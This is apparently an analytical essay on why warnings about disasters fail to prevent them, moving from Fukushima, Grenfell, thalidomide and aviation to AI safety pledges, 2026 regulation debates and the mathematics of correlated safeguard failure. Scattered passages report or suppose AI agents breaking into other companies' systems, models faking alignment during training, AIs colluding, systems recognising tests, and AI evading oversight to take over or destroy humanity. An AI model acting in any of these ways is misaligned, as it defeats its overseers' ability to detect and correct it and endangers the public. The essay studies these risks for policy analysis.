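At Fukushima, the warning came from inside the power company, TEPCO. A Japanese government body had concluded in 2002 that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off the coast. In 2008, engineers working for TEPCO used this assessment to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, where the buildings of the four worst-hit reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO's executives could have ordered stronger defences, but they asked a civil-engineering society to study the method instead. The company gave the figure to the regulator only on 7 March 2011, four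 days before the tsunami. The warning was less clear in 2008 than it looks now, and Japanese courts later acquitted former executives of criminal negligence, partly because the judges doubted that the estimate had been reliable enough to justify shutting the plant.

Several people warned about fires like the one at Grenfell Tower. After a fatal fire spread up the outside of a Scottish block of flats in 1999, a committee of MPs wrote that it should not take many deaths before the government acted on the risk from cladding. In 2009 a fire killed six people in Lakanal House, another London tower block, and in 2013 the coroner wrote to the responsible minister to recommend a review of the official fire-safety guidance. The department had still not published a new version when Grenfell burned in 2017. In November 2016 a residents' group at Grenfell had written on its blog that only a catastrophe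 would expose the landlord's incompetence. The MPs, the coroner and the residents could do little except ask for action from ministers, who could have changed the guidance, and from the landlord, who could have changed the building.

Other industries also had early warnings, but AI is unusual in that the heads of its leading companies gave them in public. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, which is hostile to these warnings, observes that even the nuclear industry always minimised its risks. A developer that has publicly warned of extinction will find it hard to plead ignorance later. Public warnings make it less likely that everyone will miss the danger, but people can still know about it and excuse it. TEPCO's executives are the closest precedent, since they had both the warning and the power to act on it.

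TEPCO's estimate was also much more specific than most warnings about AI. Engineers can design a wall for a 15.7-metre wave, or move the emergency generators out of its reach. The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI contained no comparable guidance on which test results should stop which models.

### Preparing for a pandemic

Pandemics are a good test of whether attention protects people, because governments had planned for one and researchers had scored the plans. In October 2019, shortly before the first known cases of Covid-19, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and the average was 40.2 out of 100. The United States ranked first with 83.5, the United Kingdom second with 77.9, and New Zealand 35th. More than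 a million Americans then died of Covid-19, while New Zealand had one of the lowest death rates in the world.

Several early studies found that countries with higher scores reported more deaths, but this doesn't show that preparation increased deaths. High-scoring countries tend to be rich, and rich countries have more old people, who are much more likely to die of Covid-19. Rich countries also test more people and record deaths more completely, and the virus probably reached them sooner through their busy airports.

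The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) tried to allow for such differences in a study of 177 countries published in *The Lancet*. They found no meaningful link between the index and either infections or the share of infected people who died. The age of the population explained about 47 per cent of the variation in that share. Trust seemed to matter more than preparedness scores. They estimated that, if the link between trust and infections was causal, raising people's trust in one another to Denmark's level would have cut infections worldwide by about 40 per cent, and raising trust in government to Denmark's level would have cut them by about 13 per cent.

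Ledesma and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *BMJ Global Health*. After adjusting for age and income, they found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, a measure that includes deaths not officially attributed to Covid-19. But the result did not hold when they used excess death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Preparation probably helped somewhat, though much less than a reader of the 2019 rankings would have guessed.

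The index mostly measured what a country could do, and a government with good laboratories and detailed plans could still respond late. In 2019 US officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which revealed confusion about which agency was in charge. The same confusion hampered the real response in 2020. Similarly, a count of AI companies' safety teams, tests and published plans would measure their capacity to respond to a danger, but not their willingness to delay a profitable model.

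### The year 2000 problem and Asilomar

For decades, programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers might have read the year 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars checking and repairing their systems, and few serious failures occurred when 1 January 2000 arrived. One of the worst was at a hospital in Sheffield, England, where a program miscalculated mothers' ages, so more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

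People still disagree about how much the Y2K repairs achieved. Sceptics, including the economist John Quiggin, point out that countries and small businesses that had done very little also had few problems. Defenders reply that those countries depended less on computers, and that many used software that foreign suppliers had already fixed. During testing, engineers had also found faults that would have stopped real systems. Both sides may be partly right, since the repairs could have prevented serious failures in banks and power companies even if much of the other spending was unnecessary.

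Attention to the Y2K bug clearly led to action, whether or not the repairs were worthwhile. Everyone knew the deadline, and a company could test a system by setting its clock forward. A company that did nothing would mostly hurt itself. Regulators also applied pressure. US bank examiners checked whether each bank was ready, and the Securities and Exchange Commission told listed companies to report their progress. Catastrophic AI risk has no known deadline or agreed repair, and much of the harm would fall on people outside the company responsible.

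Genetic engineering is a closer comparison because scientists warned about the risks of their own work. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed riskier. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the meeting's recommendations into guidelines the following year, and researchers who ignored them could lose their grants.

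Admirers say that scientists kept to the pause and adopted precautions before anyone was hurt. Critics answer that the experiments turned out much safer than feared, so the lack of accidents is weak evidence that the precautions worked. They also object that the organisers left biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda, and that self-regulation helped scientists avoid stricter law. Congress considered several bills in 1977 but passed none.

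Scientists gave up fairly little in the Asilomar pause. It lasted months, affected a small group of academics, and came before an industry could lose money from it. Genentech, the first major company to commercialise recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976. AI companies issued their warnings while they were already competing for customers, so they give up far more by keeping a similar promise to pause.

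### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

People can sincerely warn of a danger, and even promise to address it, without changing anything, because they can later withdraw the promise. If they have an enforceable duty to address it, an outsider can punish them if they don't.

The best-known commitment is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, in which the company promised to pause if a model became dangerous before the necessary safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company switched these filters on in May 2025.

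On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. It kept its existing safeguards, but moved many of the stronger ones it had planned into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. An executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also thought it could not provide some of the strongest safeguards by itself. No one could yet achieve the level of security meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model.

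The thresholds had also proved harder to apply than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. Another difficulty, described by Williams and Freund, was that the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger a costly pause.

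Williams and Freund were particularly concerned about the lost promise at first, but they came to see the update more positively as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and a footnote in the earlier policy had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They welcomed the new risk reports and the published list of safety goals, but noted that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May. A company may have good reasons for each revision, but outsiders cannot rely on a promise that it can rewrite every few weeks.

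The episode is also evidence about Pichai's forecast. Anthropic had hoped that governments would see the danger more clearly as models approached its thresholds, and would help impose safeguards. In February it reported that government engagement was "not something that is happening organically as AI becomes more capable". By then, models had been growing more capable for more than two years without the rally Pichai had forecast.

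### Calls to slow down

Momentum for slowing AI development began to build in the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. Altman said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would be better off if both held back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the other does.

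On 28 July employees of the leading developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had more than 1,200 signatures within a day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi pointed out that this was a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

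Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that current models are useful for research on controlling stronger ones, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about this. Amodei had become more worried because AI was speeding up the development of its successors, and because a more capable group of agents that behaved like OpenAI's might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. The essay proposes three steps, of which Anthropic could take only the first alone: evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

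The same month, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote to the developers. In their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe and asked the companies to agree on a framework immediately. So the companies' employees were asking government to organise a slowdown while legislators were asking the companies to do it. Both requests are reasonable, because companies could start sooner and governments could enforce the limits. But they also fit Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that each side looks to the other to act.

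In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace the most advanced models. Amodei still opposed a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, which had collected Amodei's signature in 2023, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signers include Soares, who wants to stop the race to superintelligence,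 and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, but they agree that Anthropic's warnings are no substitute for safe conduct.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Some critics think the warnings are mainly a business strategy. AlgorithmWatch argues that executives in other industries respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives draw attention away from present harm by talking about the end of civilisation. Warning that a system could destroy the world also makes the system sound powerful. Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that the world might benefit from slower AI development, days after filing confidentially to go public. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing".

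The history of warnings about AI suggests that they are not only a marketing tactic by AI leaders. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they advised Altman and Elon Musk against founding OpenAI, and advised Amodei before he joined it against making AI systems ever larger. The AI researcher David Krueger likewise told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that concern about extinction is decades old, although company heads may sometimes exaggerate it to promote their products.

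Executives have also sometimes said less about catastrophic risk when the audience could regulate them. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he did not mention that threat to Congress in 2023, and talked instead about privacy, disinformation and jobs. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that senior people softened their language in public, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence.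 An ordinary company would hardly advertise that it had no plan, although many people read even this as marketing because Anthropic was about to go public.

The financial evidence is less helpful. Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors that its views on safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). But companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. Investors still bought more than $81 billion of shares, which could mean either that warnings helped the company or that investors ignored them.

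Yudkowsky and Soares add that we can learn little about whether the technology is dangerous from a chief executive's motives. They are right, but motives do affect how much protection to expect from a warning. A company that sincerely fears a catastrophe may accept a burdensome rule, while one that only wants attention will probably resist it.

### From warning to law

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Anthropic cautiously supported an amended version. The governor vetoed the bill in September.

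Weaker laws have passed since then. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic regards such laws as a success of its own policy, which helped inspire them. California can enforce this duty with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer may weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and explains the change, so SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

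Congress has moved more slowly. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would require incident reports and outside audits. Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of September the talks had stalled, and Senator Ted Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

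Distrust of the companies is one obstacle. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should regulate itself when Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race. Others object to regulation as such. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

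The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. If negotiators kept that clause but dropped the duty of care and the power to block models, American developers could have fewer enforceable duties than they have now.

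## How much the past cases can show

People know about Grenfell, Fukushima and the 737 MAX because the safeguards failed. Few remember the times a laboratory rejected cladding or a regulator sent an aircraft design back for more work. A list of disasters shows that joint failure is possible but not how often it happens, because it leaves out dangers that somebody caught in time.

### Cases chosen by their outcome

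Political scientists had the same problem when they studied revolutions only in countries that had had one. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explained that a researcher who examines two fast-growing countries can find out what they have in common, but that this is "only half the information needed". The researcher also needs to know whether slow-growing countries have it too.

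Many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps growth because Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had all grown quickly while their governments tightly controlled trade unions. Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression and compared the scores with the countries' growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the wider sample it accounted for 7 per cent, and countries with more repression grew slightly more slowly, if anything.

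Geddes also tested the sociologist Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign military threats set off revolutions. Skocpol had based the theory mainly on France, Russia and China. Among Latin American countries with the social structure the theory required, Geddes found eight cases in which a country lost a war and was invaded or lost territory. Only one of these defeats, Bolivia's in 1935, was followed by a revolution within 20 years.

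In the 737 MAX, Grenfell and Fukushima cases, the people checking a company depended on it for information. But regulators depend on companies for information about almost every aircraft, medicine and reactor, including those that have never hurt anyone. The inquiries traced the steps from missing data to a wrong decision, which is good reason to think that dependence contributed to the disasters. They don't show how often such dependence leads to joint failure. The Gujarat trial is more informative here because it compared auditors who depended on the companies with auditors who didn't.

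Studying more disasters doesn't remove selection bias. *Learning from Regulatory Disasters* (Black, 2014) considers a mine explosion in New Zealand, the Macondo oil spill, a fuel-depot explosion in England and the rescue of the Royal Bank of Scotland. A fault that turns up in all four is less likely to be peculiar to one industry, but it may be just as common in mines and banks that never got into trouble. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias, adds that the bias should worry even researchers who don't want to generalise beyond their cases.

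Lawmakers can also learn the wrong lesson from a disaster. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* (2013) describes an argument by Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese that hasty reforms after a disaster can contribute to the next one. Geddes still thinks studies of chosen cases are ideal for working out in detail how something happens and for finding plausible causes. Researchers then have to test those causes on cases that turned out differently.

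### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

One such case is the US review of thalidomide, which began with most of the conditions for a joint failure. Thalidomide was a German sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a month into her job as a reviewer at the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), began to review an application from the William S. Merrell Company to sell it in the United States. Merrell supplied the evidence, expected large profits and regarded approval as a formality.

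UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that Kelsey found the application "just too positive" and noticed that it relied on anecdotes instead of clinical data. In February 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage. She wrote to Merrell that it had apparently known of such evidence and not frankly disclosed it, and she asked for proof that the drug would not harm a fetus. A Merrell executive complained to her superior that her letter was "somewhat libelous", but the superior backed her. Kelsey rejected the application four times. Merrell withdrew its fifth attempt after doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects.

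About 8,000 children worldwide were born with missing or malformed limbs. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States, ten of them from samples that Merrell had given to 1,267 doctors in a supposed trial. Even this success was incomplete, because the company could hand out the drug before the regulator approved it.

Kelsey depended on Merrell for most of her information, much as the FAA depended on Boeing. But she also had a source that Merrell did not control, and a law that Congress passed in 1938, after the sulfanilamide deaths, put the burden of proof on the company. She may also have been a lucky choice. FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* notes that the agency had only a handful of medical officers, and a less stubborn one might have given in to Merrell. The case shows that a company's control of information and strong commercial pressure don't always produce a joint failure. We can't infer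 how often they do from Kelsey and Boeing, because people remember both cases for their extraordinary outcomes.

### The airline record

Aviation data come closer to giving a rate. The risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra described in MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. The rate fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25.

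Both 737 MAX crashes happened in 2018–22, yet that was the safest period in Barnett and Reig Torra's study. So a regulator can take part in a notorious joint failure while the system it belongs to keeps getting safer.

Comparing airline deaths by country can also put the blame for a failure on the wrong regulator. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by their safety records, and the third group had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the first. Indonesia and Ethiopia, the home countries of the two airlines whose 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, are in the third group. The United States is in the first, although an American company designed the aircraft and an American regulator approved it.

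An accident rate also doesn't measure how often regulators, companies and experts fail together. An aircraft can crash because of a pilot's mistake that no regulator could have foreseen, and a dangerous design can pass every check but never cause a crash because the conditions that would expose it never arise. Barnett suggests that better technology, extensive training and the work of regulators and accident investigators have all made flying safer. The falling death rate fits that explanation but doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

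The result also depends on when the study ends. Geddes describes a study of Chilean inflation that the economist Albert Hirschman ended in 1961, after two years of unusually low rates. Hirschman suggested that Chile would gradually learn to control inflation, but within about a decade it had hyperinflation. A study of airline safety that ended in 1977 would have found a risk about 39 times as high as one that ended in 2022. A study of AI that ends in December 2026 will finish just after a run of alarming near misses, which may turn out to be temporary or the start of something worse.

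### What a fair count would include

A fair count would cover serious dangers whether or not they led to disaster, and record who noticed each one and who acted on it. It would include the safety problems that the UK and US government institutes found in AI models, as well as Anthropic's overlooked break-ins.

Successes would be the hardest cases to find. The American public learned of Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide only in July 1962, after a senator's staff leaked the story to *The Washington Post* to build support for a drug bill. Most refusals get no such publicity, and a company that quietly drops a dangerous product has little reason to announce it. Failures can also go unreported. IATA found that only 63 per cent of investigations into air accidents between 2019 and 2023 had produced the reports that international rules require. In Africa, the figure was only 19 per cent.

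The researcher would also have to decide what counts as one case. If each country is a case, thalidomide gives 46 failures and one success, a failure rate of 98 per cent. If each drug is a case, thalidomide is one case that is hard to classify. Counting countries would exaggerate the evidence, because many of them trusted the same manufacturer's assurances, and some, such as Britain, had no regulator that vetted new medicines. Similarly, if six AI developers all relied on one flawed benchmark, a researcher shouldn't treat their shared mistake as six independent pieces of evidence.

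### When every safeguard has to miss

Without a fair count, we can still work out how much difference a common cause could make. Take again three safeguards that each miss a danger 10 per cent of the time, and so all miss it 0.1 per cent of the time if their misses are unrelated. A common cause need not defeat every safeguard whenever it strikes. Suppose that it is present 5 per cent of the time, and that each safeguard then misses with probability 0.9. To keep its overall rate at 10 per cent, each must miss with probability

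(0.1 − 0.05 × 0.9) / 0.95 ≈ 0.058

when the common cause is absent. If the safeguards' misses are otherwise unrelated, the chance that all three miss is

0.05 × 0.9³ + 0.95 × 0.058³ ≈ 0.037, or about 3.7 per cent.

The common cause makes joint failure about 37 times more likely. But correlation can't raise the probability of joint failure above 10 per cent, because all three safeguards can miss only when the best one does, which happens 10 per cent of the time. For joint failure to be 90 per cent likely, every safeguard must miss at least 90 per cent of the time. So someone who thinks AI's safeguards are nearly certain to fail together has to show both that each one is weak and that they share a fault.

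A pessimist could reply that the 10 per cent is an average over easy and hard dangers, and that the most capable AI systems will pose the hard ones. When the common cause is present, the three safeguards in the example miss the danger together 73 per cent of the time. If every dangerous system could recognise a test, for instance, 73 per cent would be the right figure. This is a good reply if the pessimist has evidence that the cause will be present in AI, but past disasters can't supply that evidence.

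### When a single failure is enough

Some arguments for disaster have the opposite, disjunctive structure, in which disaster happens if even one safeguard fails. The same common cause then makes disaster less likely, because the safeguards tend to fail together, which leaves more occasions when none of them fails.

| | Unrelated misses | Common cause 5 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster only if all three miss | 0.1% | 3.7% |
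| Disaster if any one misses | 27% | 21% |

The 27 per cent is 1 − 0.9³. With the common cause, the chance that none of the three misses is 0.05 × 0.1³ + 0.95 × 0.942³ ≈ 0.794, which leaves a risk of about 21 per cent that at least one does. This risk can't fall below 10 per cent, the rate for a single safeguard, however strongly the failures are correlated.

In the forum post *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), Nate Soares put the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can, would ruin humanity within our lifetimes at over 90 per cent. Soares argued that ruin is likely because so many things have to go right. The world must give at least one careful organisation enough time, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisation must be able to tell a real solution from a fake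 one.

Soares anticipated the objection about correlation and accepted it. A world competent enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others, so humanity's chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. But Soares thinks humanity's general competence, which affects all of these problems, is low, and cites the US government's response to COVID-19 as evidence.

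Some invented numbers show how much he conceded. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity turns out to be competent, in which case each of three problems has a 90 per cent chance of going well. Otherwise each has a 20 per cent chance. Taken separately, each problem then has a 27 per cent chance of going well, and multiplying the three gives about 2 per cent. The correct figure is

0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.08, or 8 per cent.

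That is four times as high, but it still leaves a 92 per cent chance of ruin. Nearly all the hope comes from the possibility that humanity is more competent than it looks, and Soares says most of his own remaining hope lies there too. So his confidence depends much more on his low opinion of humanity's competence than on the length of the list. Historical cases can inform that opinion, but they would have to include times when people coped well.

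A commenter called titotal pointed out that Soares had also left unstated the premise that an early AI with the wrong goals would succeed in defeating humanity. If a failure of alignment leads to ruin only some of the time, the chance of ruin is lower than the chance of such a failure. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes another disjunctive argument, on a related question. It lists several advantages that AI could have over people, such as speed and mathematical ability, and argues that many of them would each be enough for it to outperform humans quickly. Such a list is also weaker evidence than it looks if its items tend to be true or false together.

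### Which structure AI's safeguards have

Before a release, the developer, a government institute and an outside auditor test an AI model for many of the same dangers, and any one of them could raise the alarm. A danger they all test for goes undetected only if all three miss it, so anything that makes them fail together raises the risk.

Warnings aren't enough, though, while the developer decides whether to delay the release. If the developer would ignore a serious warning 30 per cent of the time, the chance of a dangerous model being released can't fall below 30 per cent, however many evaluators find the danger. Kelsey's refusal worked because the FDA made the decision.

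One failure anywhere in the industry may be enough. Suppose six developers each build a dangerous system, and each has the three safeguards described earlier. If all the safeguards fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one system gets through is 0.6 per cent. If each developer's safeguards share a common cause of failure, unrelated to the other developers', the chance rises to 20 per cent. If a single common cause affects the whole industry, the chance is about 5 per cent.

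The industry-wide cause is less likely than separate causes to let any dangerous system through, but when it does, it usually lets several through together. Which is worse depends on the danger. If one superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone, only the chance of at least one failure matters. If each failure causes a separate, limited accident, both lead to the same number of accidents on average, but six at once would be much harder to deal with.

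### Alignment techniques that could fail together

Auditors and regulators are a second line of defence, after the developer's own safety measures. Developers increasingly describe those measures as defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection in case one fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked at how far the layers share weaknesses. They point out that ten layers give no more protection than one if they always fail under the same conditions.

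Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. One is that companies may avoid a method that makes their systems much less capable. Another is a very large or sudden gain in ability. A model may also learn early in training to pretend that it shares its makers' goals, or several AIs may collude. A fifth condition is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. The last two are that good answers may be almost as hard to recognise as to produce, and that a model may behave well only in situations like those in its training.

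| Technique | How it works | What might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | Gains in ability, early deception, emergent misalignment, answers that are hard to judge, bad generalisation |
| AI feedback | An AI rates the answers, using written principles | The same, plus collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | The same as AI feedback |
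| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | The same as AI feedback, except early deception; perhaps cost |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change patterns inside the model that correspond to ideas such as honesty | Early deception, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | Cost, gains in ability, perhaps collusion |
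| Iterated distillation and amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the combined result | Cost, early deception, collusion, bad generalisation |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the three cheapest techniques to add to current training, but they share almost all their weaknesses. A developer that used all three would have much less protection than three techniques with different weaknesses would give. Scientist AI and iterated distillation and amplification avoid several of the shared weaknesses, but they cost more. A company that fears falling behind its competitors is therefore unlikely to choose them, though Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might.

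They are most hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, which they say would prevent almost all the failures. Debate should expose early deception, and representation engineering should withstand most of the other failures. But by their own analysis, bad generalisation threatens both methods, so the two would still share a serious weakness.

The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It also can't show how strongly the techniques' failures are correlated, because a shared condition might defeat each technique only occasionally. Suppose the common cause in the earlier example made each safeguard miss with probability 0.3 instead of 0.9. With the same overall miss rates, all three would miss only 0.2 per cent of the time, close to the figure for independent safeguards.

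Experiments with AI-written software give some idea of how strongly failures are correlated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. As with the students' programs in 1986, different models' programs failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. A majority vote among five programs helped, but gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. However, failing a programming test is quite different from hiding a dangerous goal, and the two kinds of failure may not be equally correlated.

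### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientists may never manage to build extremely powerful AI, or humanity may ban it. If neither happens, powerful AI may have goals that lead it to leave people alone, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy them. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Destruction here includes a permanent loss of human autonomy.

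Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each of the four stories fails. Someone who gives each story a 50 per cent chance of success gets a 6.25 per cent risk of destruction. A strong optimist who gives each 90 per cent gets 0.01 per cent, and a pessimist who gives each 10 per cent gets about 66 per cent. Two mixed sets of estimates give 22 and 48 per cent. If each story has a 5 to 25 per cent chance of success, the risk is between 32 and 81 per cent. (The paper's lower figure is 24 per cent, which would require a 30 per cent chance.) They conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5 per cent, and that the strong optimist is unreasonable.

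Each of the four estimates is the chance that a story fails *given that the earlier ones have failed*, so multiplying them doesn't assume that the failures are independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, about a similar calculation, that the multiplication rule for probabilities doesn't require independence.

The difficulty is in choosing the numbers. It is easy to ask how likely oversight is to work in general and then put that answer into the formula. The formula needs the chance that oversight works in a world where powerful AI exists and has dangerous goals. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the two problems overlap, because an AI in conflict with humanity would be harder to control. Suppose that someone starts with 50 per cent for each story, then remembers this overlap and raises the chance that oversight fails to 80 per cent. The risk of destruction becomes

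0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10, or 10 per cent instead of 6.25.

Ignoring the overlap matters most for optimists. If each story has a 10 per cent chance of failing, correlation could raise the risk that all four fail from 0.01 per cent to as much as 10 per cent, a thousandfold increase. For a pessimist who gives each story a 90 per cent chance of failing, that risk could rise only from 66 to 90 per cent. People who are reassured by having several good safeguards therefore have the most reason to check whether those safeguards are independent.

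One safeguard's success can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further development, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first AI had destroyed the city, a ban might have followed and saved everyone else. They suggest that campaigners should be ready to use any accident or near miss to argue for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

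### How to discount the past

Suppose that somebody did make a fair count and found 4 joint failures in 20 dangers, which is an invented result. How much should that change our estimate for AI? One simple method begins with an even prior, an opening view that treats every possible rate of joint failure as equally likely. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases to the record, one joint failure and one success. The estimate for the next case is then

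(1 + 4) / (2 + 20) ≈ 0.23, or 23 per cent.

A critic may say that AI is too different from aviation and nuclear power for each old case to count in full. If each counts for a quarter, the record is equivalent to 1 joint failure in 5 cases, and the estimate becomes 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If the old cases count for nothing, the estimate returns to the prior of 50 per cent. In this example, rejecting the comparison makes AI look more dangerous, because the rate of joint failure in the old cases was lower than the prior.

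With a different prior, the same criticism has the opposite effect. Someone might start with a prior of 2 per cent, held as firmly as if they had already seen one joint failure in 50 cases. Giving the 20 cases full weight raises their estimate to 7 per cent, while giving them quarter weight raises it to about 4. Two people can therefore agree about the history and its relevance but still disagree about AI because they started with different priors.

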